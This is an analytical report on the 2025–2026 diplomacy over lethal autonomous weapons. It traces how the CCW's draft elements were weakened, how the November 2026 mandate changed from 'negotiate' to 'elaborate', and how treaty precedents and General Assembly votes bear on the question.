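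The rules followed the two-tier approach that had also come up in the Disarmament Commission. The first tier repeated existing bans, such as those on inherently indiscriminate weapons and on attacks against civilians. It also prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This prohibition has an old basis too, but it turns the general ban on indiscriminate attacks into a test for a particular machine. If the drone's owners cannot say what it will do when farm vehicles cross its search area, they may not launch it there.

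Under the second tier, states could use all other autonomous weapons within the law and with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should do this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning in real time, and make sure that someone can deactivate it or that it deactivates itself. A commander would have to justify the drone's fifty square kilometres and six hours. But the draft set no maximum, so a state could decide that six hours suited the context.

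Before deployment, states should review whether a weapon is lawful, test it in realistic simulations and counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The part on accountability repeated the 2019 principle almost word for word. It would also have required states to maintain effective mechanisms for investigating incidents that might involve violations of humanitarian law, and to train the people who use the weapons.

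### What states changed by September 2026

The chair's characterization of autonomous weapons changed several times. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, notes that the December draft restored the word "identify" and dropped a definition of "lethal". Adding "identify" narrows the category, because a weapon that only selects among targets a human has already identified may no longer belong to it. Sari (2026) quotes another of the chair's versions, which refers to "a human operating the system" instead of an operator carrying out particular tasks.

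On the last afternoon of the talks, 4 September, the chair read out his understanding of the paragraph up for adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, the test was what a system "is capable of", and the group had not adopted proposals to go by its purpose or primary function. A state therefore cannot take a weapon out of the category of autonomous weapons by saying that it built the autonomous mode for emergencies. But the paragraph now also mentioned a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack had chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. A system that chooses within a whole class of targets remains in the category, but one sent against an identified formation apparently does not. On this reading, a drone sent to attack any tank in a valley is an autonomous weapon, but the same drone may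 not be one if it is sent against a column that scouts have just reported. That would exclude many munitions that armies already own. The chair's explanation is on record, but it isn't part of the text, and a later delegation could dispute it.

Digital Watch's summary of the draft of 8 November 2024 includes a prohibition on systems that lack context-appropriate human control. By December 2025, the text described human judgement and control as "needed to ensure" compliance with international law. The later wording is weaker. Under a ban, a weapon without human control is unlawful for that reason alone, but if control is a means of complying with the law, a state can argue that it complies by other means.

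In September 2026 the order of the words seems to have changed as well. In the transcripts, Türkiye and the United States both refer to "control and human judgment", where "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgment. Washington had a reason beyond keeping its options open, having argued in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that judgment over the use of force differs from control over the weapon. An operator may control every function and still approve the machine's suggestions by reflex. Conversely, ship defences such as Phalanx hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less control may sometimes be more appropriate. This is a fair objection to calling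 for control without qualification. It is less convincing for the long search in the example, where speed matters less and the situation on the ground can change after the commander has made her judgment.

**Manufacture and transfer.** The December draft had a paragraph under which states "shall refrain from" manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with an exception for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. The chair removed it on 3 September. He explained, in the United Nations (2026) transcript, that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it was treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He thought the provision might return in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the text to cover the transfer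 and diversion of such weapons. Without this paragraph, the elements offer little to states that mainly fear the weapons will spread to armed groups.

States dropped several other passages. The table lists the main ones, drawing on Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and the French delegate's list of what was missing. The last row draws on a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

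| Passage | Where it had stood | Likely effect of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Due regard for ethical considerations | December 2025 | Legality becomes the only test |
| Taking the rules into account in design and development | December 2025 | The rules bear on use, although engineers settle much of what a user can control |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | July 2026 | An army need not be able to reconstruct why a weapon chose its target |
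| Legal review of modified weapons | December 2025 | It is unclear whether a software update calls for a new review |
| Limits on a weapon's changing its own mission parameters | December 2025 | States still have to settle how far a weapon may adapt after launch |
| Restriction to military objects | December 2025, gone by July 2026 | Objects that are only temporarily military stay within reach |

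The four terms in the row on predictability were not in the December version but had been added by the chair's July draft. On 3 September he was still trying to keep them by adding explanations, although some delegations objected that humanitarian law has no agreed meaning for them. Within two days they had been removed, and according to the chair's later summary, the draft instead requires that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects.

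Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Both had praised the draft in the open meeting on 3 September. The American delegate described the remaining work as largely technical, saying that the text had to state legal principles correctly and should make clear what was not yet law, since delegations belong to different treaties. This concern has some merit because lawyers may later cite even a non-binding text. But the group could have kept ethics and traceability as recommendations, so dropping either altogether goes beyond correcting a legal statement.

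### The adoption

The group's session was due to end on Friday, 4 September. Late that afternoon the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially missing it, and asked delegates to return at half past seven. They adopted the report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) early on Saturday, though the official date of adoption is 4 September.

Türkiye delivered the statement it had prepared for the adoption some hours early, because there would be no opportunity later. It was ready to join consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations. It said that each "must" in the text reflected existing duties and bound a state only as far as that state's own treaties did. This matters for legal reviews because the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires them of its parties, and Türkiye is not a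 party. Türkiye also understood the references to control and human judgment to set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and not to require constant direct human control. It repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument.

Türkiye blocked nothing, but its full explanation of position put a written denial in the record that the paragraph on control creates a new duty. The statement also helps explain how such a text could pass, since states that wanted new law accepted the paragraph as a foundation for it, while Türkiye accepted it as a "technical reference".

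The states that opposed weakening the draft also set limits, but they did not keep to them. On 3 September Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. Brazil said that more dilution would be untenable, and Belgium said that the only way to build from there was up. States made further deletions over the next day and a half, and all three governments still joined the consensus. They presumably preferred a thinner text to another year like 2023. A state that can accept having no text is in a stronger position under consensus, because the others know that objecting would do it little harm.

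### Did consensus empty the text?

Several governments thought the agreement had required large concessions. At a meeting the following week to prepare the CCW's review conference, Austria called the outcome "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute, according to a United Nations transcript. Panama regretted "very important gaps", including the lack of practical guidance on human judgment and control. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that in the last hours states had substantially diluted three years of work.

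The ICRC had a more fundamental objection, which applied even before the final cuts. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for two additions to the July draft. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, since they might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expected the weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. The other addition would have limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a lawful target while it carries troops, but the troops may have left by the time the weapon strikes.

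The ICRC wanted these provisions so that the text would not "merely restate" humanitarian law. Neither appears in the chair's presentation of the adopted elements. States that oppose them can point out that soldiers are lawful targets under existing law, and Russia claims that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce harm. If that is right, banning their use against a whole class of targets might lead to more deaths. That depends on how well the weapons recognise surrender, and the drafts set no standard for that.

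The chair called the result "monumental", which is generous, but it does go somewhat further than the 2019 principles. Those did not describe the weapon, and the American delegate said that agreement on a description had "long eluded us". France stressed that the report confirms the approach of combining prohibitions with regulations. India, which opposes stigmatising the technology, said that the elements build on the 2019 principles and make them concrete. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) wrote that 128 states had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons.

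The paragraph gives 128 states a shared starting point, but not yet a shared definition. The chair himself called it a working characterization, and Türkiye accepted it as descriptive and open to revision. Delegations will still find it harder than in 2019 to argue that no such category of weapon exists, or that nobody can tell which systems belong to it.

It is also not obvious that the consensus procedure was to blame. A majority vote could probably have kept traceability and the paragraph on manufacture, but it could not have made the United States or Russia apply them. Consensus did give the objectors influence over wording they may never intend to turn into law. Russia welcomed the report and, in the same speech, repeated its case against new restrictions.

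The strongest evidence that the elements are not empty comes from their critics. The ICRC judged the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty, even without its two additions. That judgment does not automatically apply to the September text, because the ICRC had listed predictability and reliability among the things states must not lose. But Human Rights Watch found the final report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, even though it called the report significantly watered down. The elements add very little to the rules that already bound states, but they are usable as a first draft of a treaty, though its supporters will have to win back much of what they had in July.

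The report recommends that the parties consider and endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group continues. States interpreted this according to what they wanted. Austria warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing, India asked for enough time to keep deliberating, and the United States proposed several more years of work with subgroups on legal and technical questions. By then Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. These included 70 of the 128 parties, but a majority was not enough to give the group a negotiating mandate. In November the parties agreed only to elaborate an instrument, without specifying its legal nature.

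## The November 2026 review conference and the routes around a veto

By November 2026 the CCW's parties had a set of agreed elements and an expert group whose mandate was running out. They met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their Seventh Review Conference, which they hold every five years, to decide what the group should do next. A binding text would be a protocol, a set of rules on one kind of weapon that states attach to the convention and ratify separately. The parties have adopted five protocols, the latest in 2003, on explosive remnants of war. They argued mostly about whether the group could start negotiating a sixth.

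### A protocol, guidelines or more discussion

In mid-October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), the seven wanted the expert group to meet for 25 days in 2027 and to give the parties a draft protocol at their annual meeting later that year. They asked negotiators to build on the September elements but did not list any weapons to prohibit, presumably so that no state could reject the mandate over the content of a future treaty.

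Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, circulated a slower version on 23 October. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. His plan has only five more days of talks than the seven states wanted, but it gives governments an extra year to consult at home.

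The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that the expert group "should remain a forum for discussions", according to the automatic United Nations transcript.

The number of states in favour of a treaty depends on who is counting and what they count. Khaama Press, relaying a Reuters report, said about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that spoke up for a treaty during the conference. The coalition's longer list of 130 supporters must include governments outside the CCW, since the convention has only 128 parties and several of those are opposed. Only about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline in Geneva. In October, 163 states in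 the First Committee voted for a call to negotiate "an instrument", a term that does not settle the legal form.

### The case against binding rules

Russia still held that existing humanitarian law was enough, and in September it described the restrictions it opposed as "preventive". The word suggests that treaty supporters want to ban something before anyone has shown that it does harm. CCW parties did accept a preventive ban in 1995, when they agreed by consensus to prohibit blinding laser weapons, which armies had developed but hardly used. That decision was easier because few generals expected to need them.

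It is also unclear whether a ban on autonomous weapons would still be preventive. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that humans still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in use in Ukraine and Gaza. The Red Cross (ICRC) had called autonomous weapons "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) and said they were spreading fast. This disagreement may last because an outsider usually cannot tell from the wreckage whether a person approved a strike.

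The Red Cross's fear for wounded and surrendering soldiers is also an argument for new rules. Georgia Haines, one of its legal advisers, told WGCU that machines may miss the contextual signals that humans use to recognise these soldiers. Russia could accept this concern and still hold that existing law is enough, because it already forbids attacking them. States disagree about whether a general duty is sufficient when a commander cannot predict how her weapon will behave, or whether they need to agree in advance on which weapons and uses would violate that duty. Austria argued in September that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that this would undermine the law Russia relies on.

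The United States said little in public about the mandate, and the State Department declined to comment on Schialer's draft. Earlier US arguments, that judgment differs from control and that reliable AI can reduce unintentional harm, would support caution about binding text. General scepticism about international law may also have contributed. In a speech the weekend before the conference, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned against "quoting laws to men with swords". Both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times.

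The American preference for non-binding texts has some merit. Governments may accept detailed advice on testing or training that they would reject as law, and they can revise it more easily as the technology changes. But a main attraction of such texts is that states can agree on them quickly, and the United States asked for five years, more than twice as long as Schialer's timetable for a treaty.

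Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press, which lists it with the United States and Russia but does not give Israel's reasons. China abstained in the First Committee. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, told AFP that China kept a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In September, China had supported developing rules within the CCW, provided everyone could accept the mandate.

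A protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. They evidently expected a treaty to affect them anyway. Allies might refuse to join operations that break it, courts and lawyers might cite it, and a weapon that a hundred states have outlawed is harder to sell. Supporters of a treaty hope for these effects.

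### The dispute over who may speak

The conference almost didn't reach the question of legal form. CCW meetings begin by adopting an agenda and confirming the rules of procedure, and for several years Russia has objected at that stage to the role of observers, especially the European Union (EU).

Russia made its case at the September preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), another automatic transcript. It argued that chapter 10 of the rules, on outside organisations, gives them no automatic right to speak. It said they should keep to their field of expertise and, as it had already insisted in the expert group, not accuse states. Russia was willing to confirm the rules for that one meeting on these terms, and added that its consent would be "null and void" if observers ignored them. The president, Julien Thöni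 of Switzerland, noted the remarks and asked for objections. There were none, and the meeting went ahead.

That solution did not last until November. On 12 and 13 November the parties to two existing protocols, on explosive remnants of war and on mines and booby traps, held their annual meetings. Both ended without an agenda (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Russia wanted observers to speak only in one segment at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Under this proposal, the chair would have to stop the whole segment if any state complained of a breach.

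Russia had a real grievance, because the EU has often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine, and its 27 members, all parties to the CCW, can make the same criticism themselves. But the EU has spoken at these meetings as an observer since 1995, and Russia's remedy was drastic. Ireland called it "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other members objected that it would take authority away from the president. The United States also objected to the conditions, so it and Russia, the two governments that resisted a treaty, were not working together on procedure.

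On Monday 16 November Russia raised the same objection at the review conference, and the meeting stopped before noon. Six hours later Thöni was still looking for a solution. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. But the dispute predated the proposed mandate and had just paralysed two meetings on other weapons, so Russia probably did not invent it to stop a treaty. The treaty's supporters still lost time in a five-day conference.

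Russia objected to observers speaking in the formal meetings, and diplomats said its objections led to the cancellation of some of those meetings, according to the Greek news site Infocom. Delegates did much of the work behind closed doors instead, and Stop Killer Robots complained that this shut observers out of many discussions.

The review conference also ended without a formal review of how states were carrying out the convention and its existing protocols. Those protocols cover weapons that already kill people, including mines and incendiary weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that she was disappointed by the lack of a review at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties, Anews reported.

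### Earlier blockages in the CCW

Russia dated the dispute over observers to the meetings of 2022 and 2023. At the parties' annual meeting in November 2024, the agenda and the rules of procedure were again in question. The speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) shows that the Russian delegate spoke about them six times before the meeting switched to "informal mode".

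In 2025 the parties avoided the problem by cutting their annual meeting from three days to one and skipping the general debate, and they finished in 31 minutes, according to *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025). The meeting's president, from Uganda, said his nomination had depended on this short format. Delegates handled the administration, setting dates for the experts' last two sessions and for the review conference, but they discussed no substantive issues, including whether states were keeping to the rules they had already accepted.

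States also had trouble finding a president for the review conference. The Eastern European states gave up their turn, the Non-Aligned Movement could not present a candidate, and the Western group did not nominate Thöni until June 2026. An ambassador who takes the post can expect to spend the week on procedure and then be held responsible for the result.

Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". One state can hold up the agenda in the CCW, as in the Disarmament Commission, even over a demand unrelated to the meeting's subject, whereas in many other forums the chair can put a procedural dispute to a vote.

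### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

A clear majority supported Schialer's draft early in the week. The delegations then rewrote it several times, mostly in closed meetings. The table follows *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| Stage | What the group would do |
|---|---|
| Draft of 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments", all in square brackets |
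| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

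According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. The CCW is already a framework for protocols. Each new version made a binding result less certain, and by two in the morning the treaty's supporters had given up any commitment to one. They were still trying to keep the verb and the words "prohibitions and restrictions", which also appear in the convention's full title.

Russia reportedly refused both. Its head of delegation is said to have explained that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Other delegates could not check this, and it left them little to bargain with, because nothing they offered at that hour would produce new instructions. The meeting ended after four.

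Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. Other reports confirm how the text ended up, so the overall direction of the changes is clear, but it is less certain who asked for each one. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia in his headline, but all the refusals he describes in the last hours came from Russia. The United States may have objected just as firmly, or it may have found that it did not need to.

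### What the mandate asks for

The decision's key words, as Løvold quotes them, are "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They are easier to judge next to the 2021 and 2023 mandates, which two United Nations reports (2022, 2025) reproduce.

| Year | The group's task |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
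| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2026 wording uses the same verb as in 2021, when nobody thought that the group was writing a treaty. But the object of that verb has changed from possible measures to the elements of an instrument, and now to an instrument, which at least means a complete text.

"Elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted the result as a binding treaty. But the Assembly had specified a convention in that case, whereas "an instrument" could also be a declaration or a set of guidelines.

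Anews reported that the group is due to recommend a legal form in 2028, and that a binding protocol is one of the options. The group will make this decision by consensus too. Even if the experts have a text by then that all 128 parties can accept, and 110 of them want to adopt it as a protocol, a single objection would block that recommendation. A treaty supporter could also refuse to recommend mere guidelines, but the states that want no new law would lose less from a deadlock.

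The instrument is to cover how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, alongside "other possible measures". A delegation could still propose a prohibition under that heading, but its opponents could reply that the parties considered the word and removed it.

Russia and the United States both made concessions, so Løvold goes a little too far in concluding that they got what they had sought. The United States had asked for five years and a result that was non-binding from the start, but it accepted two years and left open whether the result would be binding. Russia had wanted a forum for discussions but accepted one that is supposed to produce a text. These concessions are modest compared with the majority's, but they are why some officials could welcome the outcome.

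### A significant achievement or a missed opportunity

Nakamitsu welcomed the mandate but conceded that it could be seen as falling short, since the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She mainly argued that the path to one "is still open", and urged governments to start work as early as the following Monday. Thöni said that after more than ten years of discussion, the parties had now agreed to start developing an international instrument. He took this as proof that diplomacy can still produce results in a deeply divided world. According to Infocom, a diplomat from a country that supports new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

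The Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity, and campaigners were harsher. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had described any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", but no state rejected the mandate.

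The officials and the campaigners largely agree about what happened, but they compare it with different alternatives. Nakamitsu and Thöni seem to have in mind a conference that ended with no mandate, which looked quite possible on Monday and would have left the expert group without an agreed task for 2027. The campaigners compare the result with what around 100 governments said they wanted, and some campaigners believe an open failure would have pushed those governments to negotiate elsewhere.

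The officials are right that the mandate goes further than the previous one, but two more years are unlikely to change any minds. Russia described its position in September as unchanged, and neither it nor the United States has named a condition under which it would accept binding rules.

### Treaties that began with a failed consensus

States have responded to deadlock before by moving to another forum. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons usually cite the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW, and the Arms Trade Treaty, which states moved from a consensus conference to a vote.

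At their first review conference, in 1995 and 1996, the CCW's parties tightened the rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Only around forty governments supported a total ban by the end, so no single veto was to blame, and Russia, China, India and Pakistan were among those that resisted strict limits. In October 1996 Canada invited willing states to return about a year later to sign a ban. These states finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, although they did not need one. The United States took part, asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and declined to sign when the others refused them. That December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

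The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, but it still seems to have influenced some states that haven't joined. WGCU notes that the United States over time stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stockpiles, though it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024.

**Cluster munitions.** These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many fail to explode until a civilian touches them. The United Nations' *Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument* (2006) records that six states proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument at the CCW's review conference of November 2006. Four of them, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, were also among the seven sponsors in 2026. The United States, Russia and China were among the opponents, and the parties agreed only to further work by experts. Norway then organised separate negotiations,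 and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008, again without a vote. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out.

The large producers of cluster munitions kept negotiating in the CCW on a weaker protocol that would have restricted some of their older stocks. In 2011 around fifty states rejected it because they feared it would legitimise weapons they had just banned. They may well have been right, but one result is that the main holders of these weapons accepted no new legal limits.

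The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons. A first conference to negotiate it failed in July 2012, when the United States asked for more time and Russia and others did the same. At the second, in March 2013, Iran, Syria and North Korea blocked consensus. Syria objected that the text did not cover the arming of non-state groups, and Iran objected that it did not ban sales to aggressors. Within days the General Assembly adopted the treaty, with only those three voting against. Russia, China and India abstained. China joined in 2020, but Russia and India have not. The United States voted in favour and signed the treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 it announced that it no longer intended to.

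### Whether the precedents fit AI weapons

Far more governments want rules on autonomous weapons in 2026 than wanted to ban mines in 1996 or cluster munitions in 2006, when those talks left the CCW. France and Germany, which have large arms industries, are among the countries that called for a strict timetable towards binding rules. Both joined the cluster munitions treaty although the United States did not, so American absence would not necessarily keep them out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

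Autonomous weapons are harder to identify than landmines. Inspectors can count and destroy mines, but an autonomous weapon may be an ordinary drone with a software setting that lets it attack without approval. Changing that setting could turn a lawful drone into a prohibited one. A treaty could set rules for use, as the September elements do, but other states would struggle to prove violations. The landmine treaty also drew on photographs of maimed civilians and medical records linking the injuries to mines, while campaigners against autonomous weapons can rarely show that a machine chose a particular victim.

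The weapons' military value is probably the larger problem. By the 1990s many officers thought their armies could manage without anti-personnel mines, but armed forces expect to need autonomy more each year, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A state that gives it up while its neighbour does not may put itself at a real military disadvantage. For similar reasons, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Their withdrawals suggest that a treaty without the main military powers may not hold when its members feel threatened.

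How much it matters depends on what the treaty says. The five governments left a total ban, whereas the elements on autonomous weapons mostly regulate use, so a government could keep its drones. A modest treaty like this would be easier to stay in than the landmine treaty. But it would also do less to stigmatise the weapon, and stigma was how the earlier bans influenced states that had not joined.

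The Arms Trade Treaty is an imperfect precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons. When its supporters took it to the General Assembly, they had a finished text and the backing of the United States, and only three states had objected, none of them a leading military power. There is no finished treaty on autonomous weapons, and the objectors include the United States and Russia. The Assembly could still start negotiations by majority vote, and every UN member would have a seat, unlike at a conference of invited states. But the call that 163 states supported in October was addressed to the CCW, so voting for it did not commit a government to negotiate elsewhere.

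The CCW also has a less familiar procedure, set out in Article 8. A state may propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees, he convenes a conference open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains. That takes 65 parties, and by Human Rights Watch's count 70 already favoured negotiations in September. So a majority could start talks that no single state could veto. Finishing them might be harder, because Article 8 also says that states must adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents would point this out.

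Russia said in September that discussing these weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive, and Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work. Others had begun to consider other forums before the conference opened. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties.

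The new mandate makes it harder in one respect to move negotiations outside the CCW, because hesitant governments can now say that the CCW is working on an instrument and should be given its two years. They could have said much the same in 2006, when a meeting of the parties sent the issue of cluster munitions back to the experts, but Norway announced its own conference on the day the meeting closed.

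## General Assembly resolutions on military AI

In April 2026 the United States kept the Disarmament Commission from discussing emerging technologies by refusing its agenda. Two months later, delegates met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI. The United States had voted against this meeting, but the General Assembly approved it in December 2025, and one state's objection cannot stop a vote there. The First Committee approves drafts by a simple majority, and the full Assembly never needs more than a two-thirds majority.

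Since 2023, members have adopted two series of resolutions under these rules. Austria leads the one on autonomous weapons, while the Netherlands and South Korea lead the one on military AI in general. Usually, more than 150 states vote in favour and a handful vote against.

### How a resolution works

Formally, a resolution is one long sentence whose subject is the General Assembly. The preamble gives the Assembly's reasons in clauses that begin with words like "recalling" or "concerned". The numbered operative paragraphs follow, each beginning with a verb for the action the Assembly is taking. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, reprinted in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), has thirteen paragraphs of preamble and four operative ones.

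Where a sentence appears in a resolution matters. In the preamble of the 2025 text, the Assembly notes that the Secretary-General has called for negotiations on a binding treaty, which doesn't commit any state to agreeing with him. The sponsors would probably have lost votes if they had asked the Assembly to endorse his call in an operative paragraph.

The operative verbs in a resolution differ in strength and in whom they address. When the Assembly "encourages" or "calls upon" states to act, it is giving advice, and "calls upon" is the firmer of the two. When it "requests" something of the Secretary-General, his staff are expected to do it. When it "decides" something, it settles a matter within its own power, such as its agenda or a meeting. A resolution that binds no government can therefore still lead to a report, a conference and another debate the following year. In the 2025 resolution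 on autonomous weapons, the Assembly decided only to put the subject on its agenda again in 2026, and four states voted against that.

The secretariat has to tell members how much a meeting will cost before they vote. It estimated about $78,000 for the three days in Geneva, mostly for interpretation and documents, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The secretariat also warned that it could carry out the decision only if the UN had enough cash. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that the UN's shortage of funds forced delegations to think carefully about the cost of their drafts.

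A delegation can also ask for a separate vote on a paragraph it dislikes, so that it can reject the paragraph and still support the resolution. Under consensus, a state can similarly dissociate itself from a paragraph. The table shows how the full Assembly voted on parts of the 2025 text on autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

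| Part of the resolution | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble: notes the Secretary-General's call for treaty negotiations | 140 | 3 | 14 |
| Preamble: welcomes the 2025 talks in New York | 141 | 1 | 15 |
| Paragraph 1: asks for a comprehensive approach and further exchanges | 147 | 0 | 10 |
| Paragraph 3: calls on the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 138 | 5 | 14 |
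| Paragraph 4: keeps the subject on the agenda | 145 | 4 | 8 |
| Whole text | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The paragraph on future negotiations received 26 fewer votes in favor than the whole text, mostly because 20 fewer states took part in the vote on it. Votes against and abstentions together rose by only six, so the gap does not necessarily mean that 26 states had doubts about negotiating.

### The votes from 2023 to 2026

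The next table gives the votes on both series, in the order in favour, against, abstaining.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour | States' views and a report |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Two days of talks in New York |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Call to complete the CCW elements |
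| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163 in favour, 5 against | Usually votes in December | Call to negotiate an instrument |
| Military AI, 2024 | Approved by vote | Adopted by vote | States' views and a report |
| Military AI, 2025 | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Three days of exchanges in Geneva |

The committee and the full Assembly have the same members, so their vote totals differ largely because of which states turn up. In 2024 the resolution on autonomous weapons received 161 yes votes in the committee and 166 in the full Assembly. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, traces the increase to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. It is safer to compare committee votes only with other committee votes.

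The wording on negotiations became firmer over these years. In 2023 the Assembly stressed an urgent need to address the weapons and asked for a report, without saying what should follow. In 2024 it arranged the talks in New York to support the CCW's expert group. The 2025 phrase "with a view to future negotiations" presents negotiations as the expected next step but isn't a request to begin them. The 2026 text contained a request for the CCW to begin negotiations, but left the legal form of the instrument open.

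Support in committee changed little over the four years. This may mean that most governments were ready for each new step, or that they vote yes each year because a recommendation commits them to little. The CCW conference in November 2026 lends some support to the second explanation, because far fewer countries pressed for binding rules there. However, some of the 163 states that had voted yes in October do not belong to the CCW.

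The number of opponents also stayed small, but the countries changed. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the 2023 text, while China, Israel, North Korea and five others abstained. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* records that only Belarus, North Korea and Russia were opposed in the full Assembly a year later. In December 2025 the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) lists five opponents in October 2026: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

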